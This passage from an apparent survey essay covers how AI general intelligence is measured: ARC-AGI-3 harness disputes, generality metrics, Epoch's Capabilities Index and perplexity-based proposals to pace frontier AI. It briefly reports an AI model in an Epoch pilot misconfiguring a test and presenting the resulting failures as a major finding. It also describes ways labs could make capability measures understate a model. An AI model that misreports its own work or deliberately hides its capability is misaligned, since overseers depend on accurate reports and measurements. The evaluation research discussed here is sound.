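| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the competition results of December 4. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but this figure must be an adapter score because the model's standard score is 81.2%.

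Much of the early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that these scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two months. Constantin also reports that OpenAI revised five published metrics after the launch. ARC Prize itself measured the 62.7% and 99.9%.

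### Did the test measure the model or the harness?

OpenAI had raised the matter in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled its staff. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that condenses long histories. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that tests "rarely measure models in isolation".

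The foundation originally planned to use no harness for official scores, because a general intelligence should not need special help with each new task. It had evidence that such help can make scores misleading. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built using a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness supplied a strategy that suited some games, and the researchers deserve the credit for that strategy.

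This argument is strong against harnesses designed for ARC-AGI-3 but weak against OpenAI's two settings, which contain nothing about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue".

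Constantin argues that the harness produced Astra's score. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7%, far above its 62.7% with maximum effort and the standard harness. That run should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so its gain probably came mainly from a fuller record of the game. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

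The adapter helps Astra remember, but it contains no rules or strategies, so Astra still had to work those out. The people in San Francisco could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so testing with the adapter matches the conditions of the human trials more closely. The score with the adapter is also the better guide to how well the whole system learns. The standard score depends in part on how well a model chooses what to write down, which is useful to know, but the human baseline did not measure that skill.

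The harness also affects which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness but trails it by 97.7% to 100% with the adapter. A ranking means little unless the examiner says which harness they used, as with the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula.

Competition entries rely on their harnesses even more. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests its guesses with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the score to many design, inference and training choices together rather than to any single component. The engineering is impressive, but part of the intelligence behind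 the score is Frieder's, and the system might do much worse on other kinds of tasks.

### Does the theory do any work?

Hernández-Orallo objects that Chollet's formalism "plays no operative role in the test". People design most of the tasks and use other people's results to check that they are suitably difficult. He thinks such tests saturate, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks to be told apart. C-test ONE is meant to avoid this by using tasks whose difficulty is calculated.

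The first part of the criticism is largely right. In 2019 Chollet listed the lack of any measure of generalisation difficulty as one of ARC's weaknesses, and the score for version 3 does not include one either. The formula's three main quantities are experience, priors and generalisation difficulty. The test's designers approximate experience by counting actions, try to hold priors constant by using only core knowledge, and rely on their own judgement for generalisation difficulty.

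The theory does have a small part in choosing the games. The developers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This check uses program length to control the games' variety, not their difficulty. The developers also estimated how often random play would succeed and aimed for no more than once in 10,000 attempts at a level. That sets a minimum difficulty without needing human players, though the easy first levels can fall short of it. Random play wins the first level of one game once in 355 attempts.

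The record also supports the second part of the criticism. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3's result. ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 15 months, since Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on it in June 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* described the third version as the only unsaturated test of its kind, and about six months later Astra scored within a fraction of a point of full marks on it.

ARC Prize responds that it never meant any version to last. It wants to measure the gap between current AI and human-level AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. That gap changes as AI improves, so the test has to change too. According to Faisal, a fourth version, planned for early 2027, will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

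This is a good defence of ARC-AGI as a series of checkpoints. A test that reveals something people can do easily and AI cannot is useful even if it lasts only six months. But the series does not give researchers a scale. A score of 95% on version 2 reflects different abilities from a score of 95% on version 3, and no formula converts one score to the other. Because scores stop at 100%, version 3 also cannot measure how far a model exceeds the human baseline. If most people also find version 4 hard, testing the tasks on ten members of the public will no longer be enough to set the difficulty.

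### Tests built from human games

Hernández-Orallo sees the ARC series as a return to the older idea of evaluating AI with video games, and cites work by Ying and colleagues from 2025 and 2026 as part of the same trend. The makers of ARC-AGI-3 avoided anything that resembled an existing game, but a test can also use the many games people already play. Their variety is an advantage because people invented them for enjoyment, not to expose the weaknesses of current AI.

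AI GameStore is a test made of games. According to *VISTA*, the examiner divides the agent's score in each game by the median human score and multiplies by 100, so the median person gets 100. The *VISTA* experiments combine the scores from ten public games using a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product.

With only two games, an agent that scored 400 in one and 25 in the other would get √(400 × 25) = 100, while the ordinary average would be 212.5. The geometric mean limits how much an agent can gain from one outstanding game. The specialist that beat the generalist under Legg and Hutter's formula, with full reward in one environment and nothing in the other two, would score 0. Scores can go above the human median of 100, although the scale still depends on which people set that median.

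Dividing by a human score does not correct for practice, however. A model may have trained on a popular game or read guides to it, while the people may have been beginners. To address this, Chollet proposed in 2019 that an examiner take a game an AI already plays well, secretly create variants that need different strategies, and measure how much experience the AI needs to reach a set level of skill in each. A program that had mastered Dota 2, for example, would have to learn a new game of the same type. Delfosse and colleagues took a similar approach with simplified Atari games, but they measured how much performance dropped, not how much practice was needed to recover.

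## What a single score says about general ability

Almost every test described so far averages an agent's results over environments, series or games. The average shows how well the agent did overall but not which tasks it did well on, so two agents with the same score can have very different abilities.

### Two agents with the same average

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary agents that both average 0.625 across six tasks. The steady agent scores 0.5 on three tasks and 0.75 on the other three. The uneven agent scores 1 on three tasks, 0.75 on a fourth and 0 on the last two.

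The tasks contain problems of different difficulty, and the uneven agent solves the easy ones and fails the hard ones, as an agent with limited resources might be expected to. The steady agent looks more general because it achieves something on every task, but it fails some problems at every level of difficulty and never solves any problem of one particular kind. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call an agent general if it solves the whole range of problems up to some difficulty.

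Their measure starts from a curve, ψ(h), which gives the agent's success rate on problems of difficulty h. Three quantities follow from it:

- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve.
- Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M is the same area with each success multiplied by its difficulty, ∫ h × ψ(h) dh.
- Generality is 1/S.

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing harder has M = Ψ²/2, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. Replacing an easy success with a hard one raises both M and the spread. The table applies the formulas to three invented agents, with difficulties from 0 to 10.

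| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6, nothing above | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | about 7.1 | about 0.14 |

All three agents would score 50% on a test with the same number of problems at each difficulty. Someone who knows how hard a problem is can usually tell whether the first agent will solve it, but can't tell whether the second will. The third agent is even more predictable than the first, but it has the lowest generality because it fails every easy problem.

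Unlike IQ, the measure doesn't depend on comparison with a population, so an examiner can apply it to a single program. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to 48 people and 12 programs solving letter series from the original C-test. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that suited them but failed simple ones that followed another pattern. Sanghi and Dowe's program had much the same weakness, which an IQ score would not have revealed.

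People vary in generality too. In a maze test with 496 participants, about 13% did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones, perhaps because they relied on a strategy that suited only some mazes.

However, an agent can score high on generality without having broad abilities. On the 2011 exercises with Good and Evil, Q-learning had about the same capability as people and higher generality, although it could do nothing else. Generality measures how consistent an agent is within a test, so a narrow test will not reveal what the agent cannot do outside it. The results also depend on how the examiner defines difficulty. Among 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the more capable ones tended to be less general under one definition (correlation −0.32) and very slightly more general under another (0.11).

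### Generality instead of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that examiners should try to measure generality instead of intelligence. It separates three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI and accepts only generality, the aim of doing well on many tasks. It does not accept stability, the belief that some fixed set of tasks represents ability, or realism, the belief that a real property called intelligence explains the results.

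Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports. The second fixes the task set at handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The second engineer's failure is a fair warning about fixed benchmarks, but the third engineer's failure proves little, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that no shared ability would serve all three sports, which is the point in dispute.

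Models' results on ARC-AGI differ considerably from their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. This is a good reason not to treat an ARC-AGI score as a measure of usefulness. It doesn't show that no general ability exists, since people may prefer an answer for its tone.

Dhar and colleagues also run into trouble when they define generality. Their first definition is a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks, which someone still has to choose. They then argue, correctly, that an average cannot distinguish a model that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest, and they turn to 1/spread. They credit the 2021 paper, but their formula for spread is different. It measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty:

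S² = ∫ (h − average difficulty of successes)² × ψ(h) dh

By this formula, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has a generality of about 0.31, and one that solves everything up to 10 has only 0.11. An agent that solves only problems between 9 and 10 gets about 3.5, the highest of the three. The 2021 formula gives that last agent 0.24 and the other two infinity. This mistake doesn't weaken the argument for looking at the whole curve, but an examiner should use the 2021 formula.

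### The case for one number

The best argument for a single score is that abilities tend to be correlated. In the early twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Chollet starts from this finding when he compares intelligence with physical fitness, and he places *g* at the top of a hierarchy of narrower abilities. If models' abilities are correlated in the same way, one number can summarise many results.

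The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for AI models. The core assumption, as Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains, is that each model has one capability, much as a chess player has one rating, and each benchmark has one difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, a form of item response theory:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

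| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models near its difficulty level but gives little information about models far above or below it. WeirdML covers a wider range of ability, but less precisely.

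A program estimates C, D and α together from a table of models' benchmark scores. Since November 2026, Epoch has used a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each. Epoch includes a model if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The raw numbers have no natural units, so Epoch scales and shifts them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The method can compare models that never took the same test if results from other models link the two tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes this as putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. This addresses a weakness of the ARC-AGI series, whose versions have no common scale. When one benchmark becomes too easy, Epoch can add a harder one without restarting the index.

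The correlations do not prove that any particular model is general. Newer models usually have more computing power and training data behind them, so their scores rise on many benchmarks together. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that *g* describes a population, and that a population with a strong general factor can still include specialists. Conversely, some individuals in their maze test were very general even though no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation.

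Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows how much a single score can hide. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index. On separate indexes, Astra scored 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so a mathematician and a programmer would have good reason to choose different models.

A single axis works even less well when the comparison includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results and finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. No single difficulty rating for such a benchmark can be right for both groups, so the analysis gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify human-level AGI using Epoch's own index, which is based only on models' results.

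### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements.

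A score of 65% does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues note that the requirements it met may have been the easy ones, and that they would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models.

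In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with the two models at the top of the index. The two had roughly equal index scores, but on Epoch's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. None of the six models in the round met the employee standard.

By the index's formula, the gap between 65% and 82% on the work tasks would correspond to about 4 points of capability if the tasks were a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, and about 11 points with WeirdML's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the index.

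This is evidence against using the index to choose a model for a particular job, but weaker evidence against the index as a summary. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so a few of them could account for much of the gap. The formula also allows for scatter in individual results, and an average over dozens of benchmarks could be accurate even if it predicts one of them badly. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges a more worrying explanation, that developers can make the index overestimate some models by optimising for benchmarks. It is harder to train a model for new work tasks that are graded by hand.

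### A profile of ten abilities

One alternative is to report several scores. *A Definition of AGI* scores ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's results on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth up to 10%, and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI. The scores below are from 2025 and are out of date.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
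|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, which includes recalling a story later or keeping to a user's corrections over time. A developer can act on those scores, whereas the total of 57% could equally describe a system that was mediocre at everything.

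Adding up the rows also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, even though it could not learn a job over several weeks. A geometric mean, which AI GameStore uses to combine games, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0, because each has at least one 0 in its column. Which rule is better depends on whether the other abilities can replace the missing one.

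The framework specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a new model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder to train for than an ordinary benchmark, but two assessors might give the same model different scores. The ten categories come from differences among people, and machines' abilities could divide up in other ways, as Sanghi and Dowe's program showed.

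### Demand scales

A profile can also describe the tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what a question demands. Some cover abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, some cover knowledge of a field, and others cover features of the question, such as how unusual it is. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has written descriptions up to level 5 and above.

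The method, called ADeLe, works as follows:

1. A language model reads each question and rates it on all 18 scales. The collection has about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.
2. The model under test answers the questions.
3. For each scale, the examiner plots the model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. A separate program learns from the ratings and results to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly.

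Suppose a model is at level 4 in logical reasoning and level 2 in natural science. It will probably solve a puzzle that requires level 3 reasoning and level 1 science, and fail a chemistry question that requires level 1 reasoning and level 4 science. If the two were equally difficult overall, a single score would predict the same result for both.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models. Microsoft, where some of the research took place, reported that the method correctly predicted whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed about 88% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. More convincingly, the method beat predictors that used the text of the questions without the scales, and its advantage was greatest on kinds of tasks and benchmarks that the predictor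 had not seen before, which are the cases an examiner wants to know about.

The ratings also show what a benchmark measures. A model that reasons well can still fail a supposed reasoning test if many of the questions require a lot of knowledge. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues more generally that average accuracy explains little about why a model succeeds and is a poor guide to where it will fail. Demand scales directly address this problem.

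ADeLe's difficulty ratings again depend on judgement, because people wrote the level descriptions and a language model applies them, whereas the C-test calculates difficulty from the shortest and fastest program. But ADeLe works on ordinary questions, for which nobody could find such a program.

### How uneven can an AGI be?

A profile doesn't settle how uneven an AGI's abilities can be. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance and generality separately. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and each level has a narrow and a general version. A general system has to reach its level on most cognitive tasks, so it can be superhuman at some and poor at a few.

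Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. "Most" is a lenient standard, so a model can come close to meeting it and still have serious gaps. Mollick considers Fable 5.2 almost there, but finds that it falls well behind people in important areas of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. A score that averages over tasks would miss them, because they lie inside tasks that the model otherwise does well.

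### What the numbers permit people to say

Whether test scores can show that AI progress is speeding up depends partly on the kind of scale they use. A ranking gives only an order. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A ratio scale, such as length, has both equal steps and a true zero.

| Score | Kind of scale | Permits | Does not permit |
|---|---|---|---|
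| *Levels of AGI* | Ranking | "It moved up a level" | "It moved up as much as last year" |
| IQ | Position in a population | "It did better than 84% of people" | "It is 15% more intelligent than average" |
| Epoch's index | Equal steps, arbitrary zero | "It gained twice as much as last year" | "It is 10% more capable" |
| C-test ONE | Bits, intended as a ratio scale | "Its ability is twice as high" | "It represents twice as much computing" |
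| *A Definition of AGI* | Share of a list of tasks | "It covers twice as much of the list" | "It is twice as intelligent" |

The scale's zero is arbitrary, so the percentage difference between two scores depends on the values chosen for the anchors. GPT-6 Astra's 166 is about 11% above GPT-5's 150. If Epoch had instead put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 and GPT-5 at 50, Astra would be at 66, or 32% above GPT-5, with no change in any of the models. The gap between Astra and GPT-5 would still be 16 points, or 0.8 times the gap between the two anchors.

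Percentage scores also distort the pace of progress. According to the formula, a model that goes from 145 to 150 on the index should gain about 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI, while one that goes from 160 to 165 should gain only about 3. Steady progress therefore looks like a sudden acceleration near the bottom of a benchmark and a slowdown near the top. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's share of freelance projects completed to a client's standard rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. AI could do six times as many of those projects, but that does not mean it had become six times as able.

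Epoch's index avoids this distortion, but its steps are equal only in a sense set by its formula. A five-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model started, about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Replacing each capability C with e^C and rewriting the formula to match would give exactly the same predictions, but progress that was linear on the old scale would be exponential on the new one. The data fit both scales equally well, so a claim that AI is improving "linearly" or "exponentially" means little unless the scale is specified.

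A claim that progress changed pace is easier to defend, because a bend in the straight line would appear on the new scale as a change in the rate of exponential growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. It compares this with the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

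When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that had held throughout, both measures would have shown the same percentage speedup. They didn't, so either the relationship changes over time or the estimates are too imprecise to match. Both measures support the claim that progress sped up in 2024, but only the index supports the claim that its speed nearly doubled.

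## How such tests could help people prepare for AGI

Epoch's index shows AI progress speeding up in April 2024, but Epoch built the index only in 2025. Anyone who wanted to respond to the speedup as it happened would have needed the index at least a year earlier. The argument for developing universal tests before AGI arrives has three steps:

1. Preparation takes time. Writing a law, securing a data centre or retraining a workforce can take years, so people need warning.
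2. The warning has to come from a scale that continues past human ability. A test on which people get full marks can show that a machine has caught up, but not how far ahead it has moved since.
3. A rule that applies above some level of ability needs an instrument that can recognise that level, and the instrument has to exist before the first system gets there.

A test becomes less useful for tracking progress as scores approach its maximum, as happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Epoch AI's index sped up in the years after 2023, but MMLU scores rose by only about two points a year, so someone who followed only MMLU might have concluded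 that progress had almost stopped.

Hernández-Orallo made this argument in *On the hunt for universal intelligence* (2011), when the anytime test was new. He said that nobody could check whether AI systems were more intelligent than those of 20 years earlier, and that tests like his might make such a check possible. He considered it "more important" that there were no theories or tools for comparing future systems that were more intelligent than people. Legg and Hutter's formula was arguably such a theory, but nobody could run it as a test.

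By 2026 Hernández-Orallo had a method for building tests that aren't calibrated on people or current AI. He argues that any benchmark calibrated that way becomes circular or soon saturates, and that examiners can avoid this because people can pose and check questions they cannot solve. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is much harder. C-test ONE applies the same asymmetry to patterns, so its items can have a difficulty in bits before any person or model has solved them. The test doesn't yet provide much warning, because only ten of its items lie in the range above the strongest model. Hernández-Orallo describes such ranges as "bounded and sparse".

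### A continuum from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues consider what happens after AGI. They describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and place it further along a continuum that ends in Universal AI, the theory behind AIXI. Legg and Hutter's score gives a way to order systems along this continuum, since a more intelligent agent earns more reward across computable environments. The formula applies only loosely here, because nobody can compute the score of a person or an organisation, and the paper's descriptions of AGI and superintelligence are informal.

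The continuum still matters for preparation. Genewein and colleagues think AGI may bring a series of large changes to society instead of a single one. If so, a test that ended at human level would stop being useful while most of the changes were still to come.

They divide forecasting into two questions, how much computing power people will have and how much ability it will produce. The first is easier to answer. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Multiplied together, these come to 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, AI developers would have 1,000 times as much effective computing power after three years. But if the true rate were 5 or 20 times a year, they would have 125 or 8,000 times as much. Genewein and colleagues warn that with growth like this, the median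 forecast may be of little use to decision-makers. This is a good reason to measure often, so that new results can correct the forecast before the error multiplies.

The second question is harder because ability might grow linearly or exponentially with computing power, or somewhere in between, and the answer depends on the scale. Hernández-Orallo offers the bit as a well-founded unit, since each extra bit of difficulty doubles the work of a blind search. If computing power grew tenfold each year, a blind search would then gain only 3.3 bits of ability a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on C-test ONE is about 73 bits above that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a gain that would take 22 years at this rate, but the two models came out less than a year apart. Neither solves problems by blind search, so researchers still have to measure how much more computing power a trained model needs for each extra bit.

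Genewein and colleagues recommend quantitatively tracking how far AI is automating AI research and what is slowing it down. They call this a "relatively modest measure" that could greatly help people forecast progress and perhaps steer it. This is narrower than tracking general intelligence, and they focus on it because AI that speeds up AI research could increase the rate of growth.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

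In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed rules that would require such a test. Their *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

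They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on very large amounts of data, and that other techniques mostly harness it.

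A simpler rule would limit the computing power used in training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic used fewer than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on computing allows increasingly capable models. Perplexity has the advantage of reflecting these improvements, because a better algorithm can lower it without extra computing.

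Leicht (2026) explains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* why such details are urgent. Leicht expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development eventually, and warns that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a better one.

### Perplexity as prediction and compression

Suppose that a language model gave the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64. By the calculation that C-test ONE applies to descriptions, they cost 1, 2 and 6 bits. The average is 3 bits, and

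perplexity = 2^(average bits per token) = 2^3 = 8

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a standard coding method can store each token in roughly log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave that token. At an average of 3 bits per token, a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 3,000 bits. With equal-length codes for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would take about 17,000.

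OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures this loss on its internal source code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual for training losses, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the model with a loss of 0.76.

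Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pre-training is still improving. But the curve was nearly flat for a long time. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, despite being almost three years apart. It also reports that OpenAI's test data are limited, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact.

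OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. This forecast gives some warning, but it doesn't show what to prepare for. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the graph came out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on its axis. A government that knew models were approaching 0.70 would not know whether to strengthen its computer networks or its laboratories for detecting disease.

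### How perplexity compares with a universal test

Like a universal test, perplexity needs no human judges and has no ceiling at human level. It is also close to the theory behind Legg and Hutter's formula, since AIXI predicts what will happen next by giving short programs the most weight, and a compressor works by finding short descriptions.

The biggest difference is the range of tasks. Legg and Hutter's formula covers every computable environment, whereas OpenAI's figures come from one company's source code. Someone has to choose the text, much as they would the weights or the reference machine in a universal test. Predicting text is also passive, so it doesn't directly test whether a model can explore or carry out a plan.

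The scale also lacks human scores, because a person can guess the next word but cannot give a probability for each of 100,000 tokens. OpenAI wants to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and a measure without a human score cannot show when a model reaches such a limit. A universal test would help most with this problem, if it worked. The 2011 experiment put people and a program on one scale, but its designers didn't believe the results, and nobody has yet given C-test ONE to people.

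Comparing labs is also difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both compress a file to 300 bits, but one reads it as 250 tokens and the other as 200. The first needs 1.2 bits per token and the second 1.5, so their perplexities are about 2.3 and 2.8, although they compress the file equally well. Counting bits per character would solve this problem, provided both labs used the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an independent body could easily assemble a shared dataset (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

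An average can also hide a rare but serious mistake. If a model predicts a 10,000-token program perfectly except for one token with a loss of 20 bits, the mistake adds only 0.002 bits per token to the average loss, but it may still make the program crash.

Finally, perplexity has a floor above 1, because part of any text is unpredictable, such as a random password in a file of code. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where the floor is. As models approach it, their scores will bunch together, as they did near the top of MMLU, but nobody will know how close the models are to the floor.

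### Anthropic's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. According to Faisal, Kaplan's evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

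| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's own index. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a rough lower bound on its capability but no upper bound. This is a serious fault in a safety limit, which must establish that a model is not too capable.

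The second drawback is that a lab could make its model's loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. For example, it could halve every probability the model gives and spread the other half evenly over the vocabulary. This raises the loss by up to one bit per token, so perplexity nearly doubles, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same, and so the model's first choice does too. An auditor would spot this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They also expect honest disputes, for instance over a lab that trains its model to predict several tokens at once.

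Limits based on test scores can give developers a reason to want low scores. Test-makers usually keep questions secret and write new ones because developers normally want high scores, but these precautions don't help against a developer that wants a low one.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model behave in unintended ways. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic is also concerned that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

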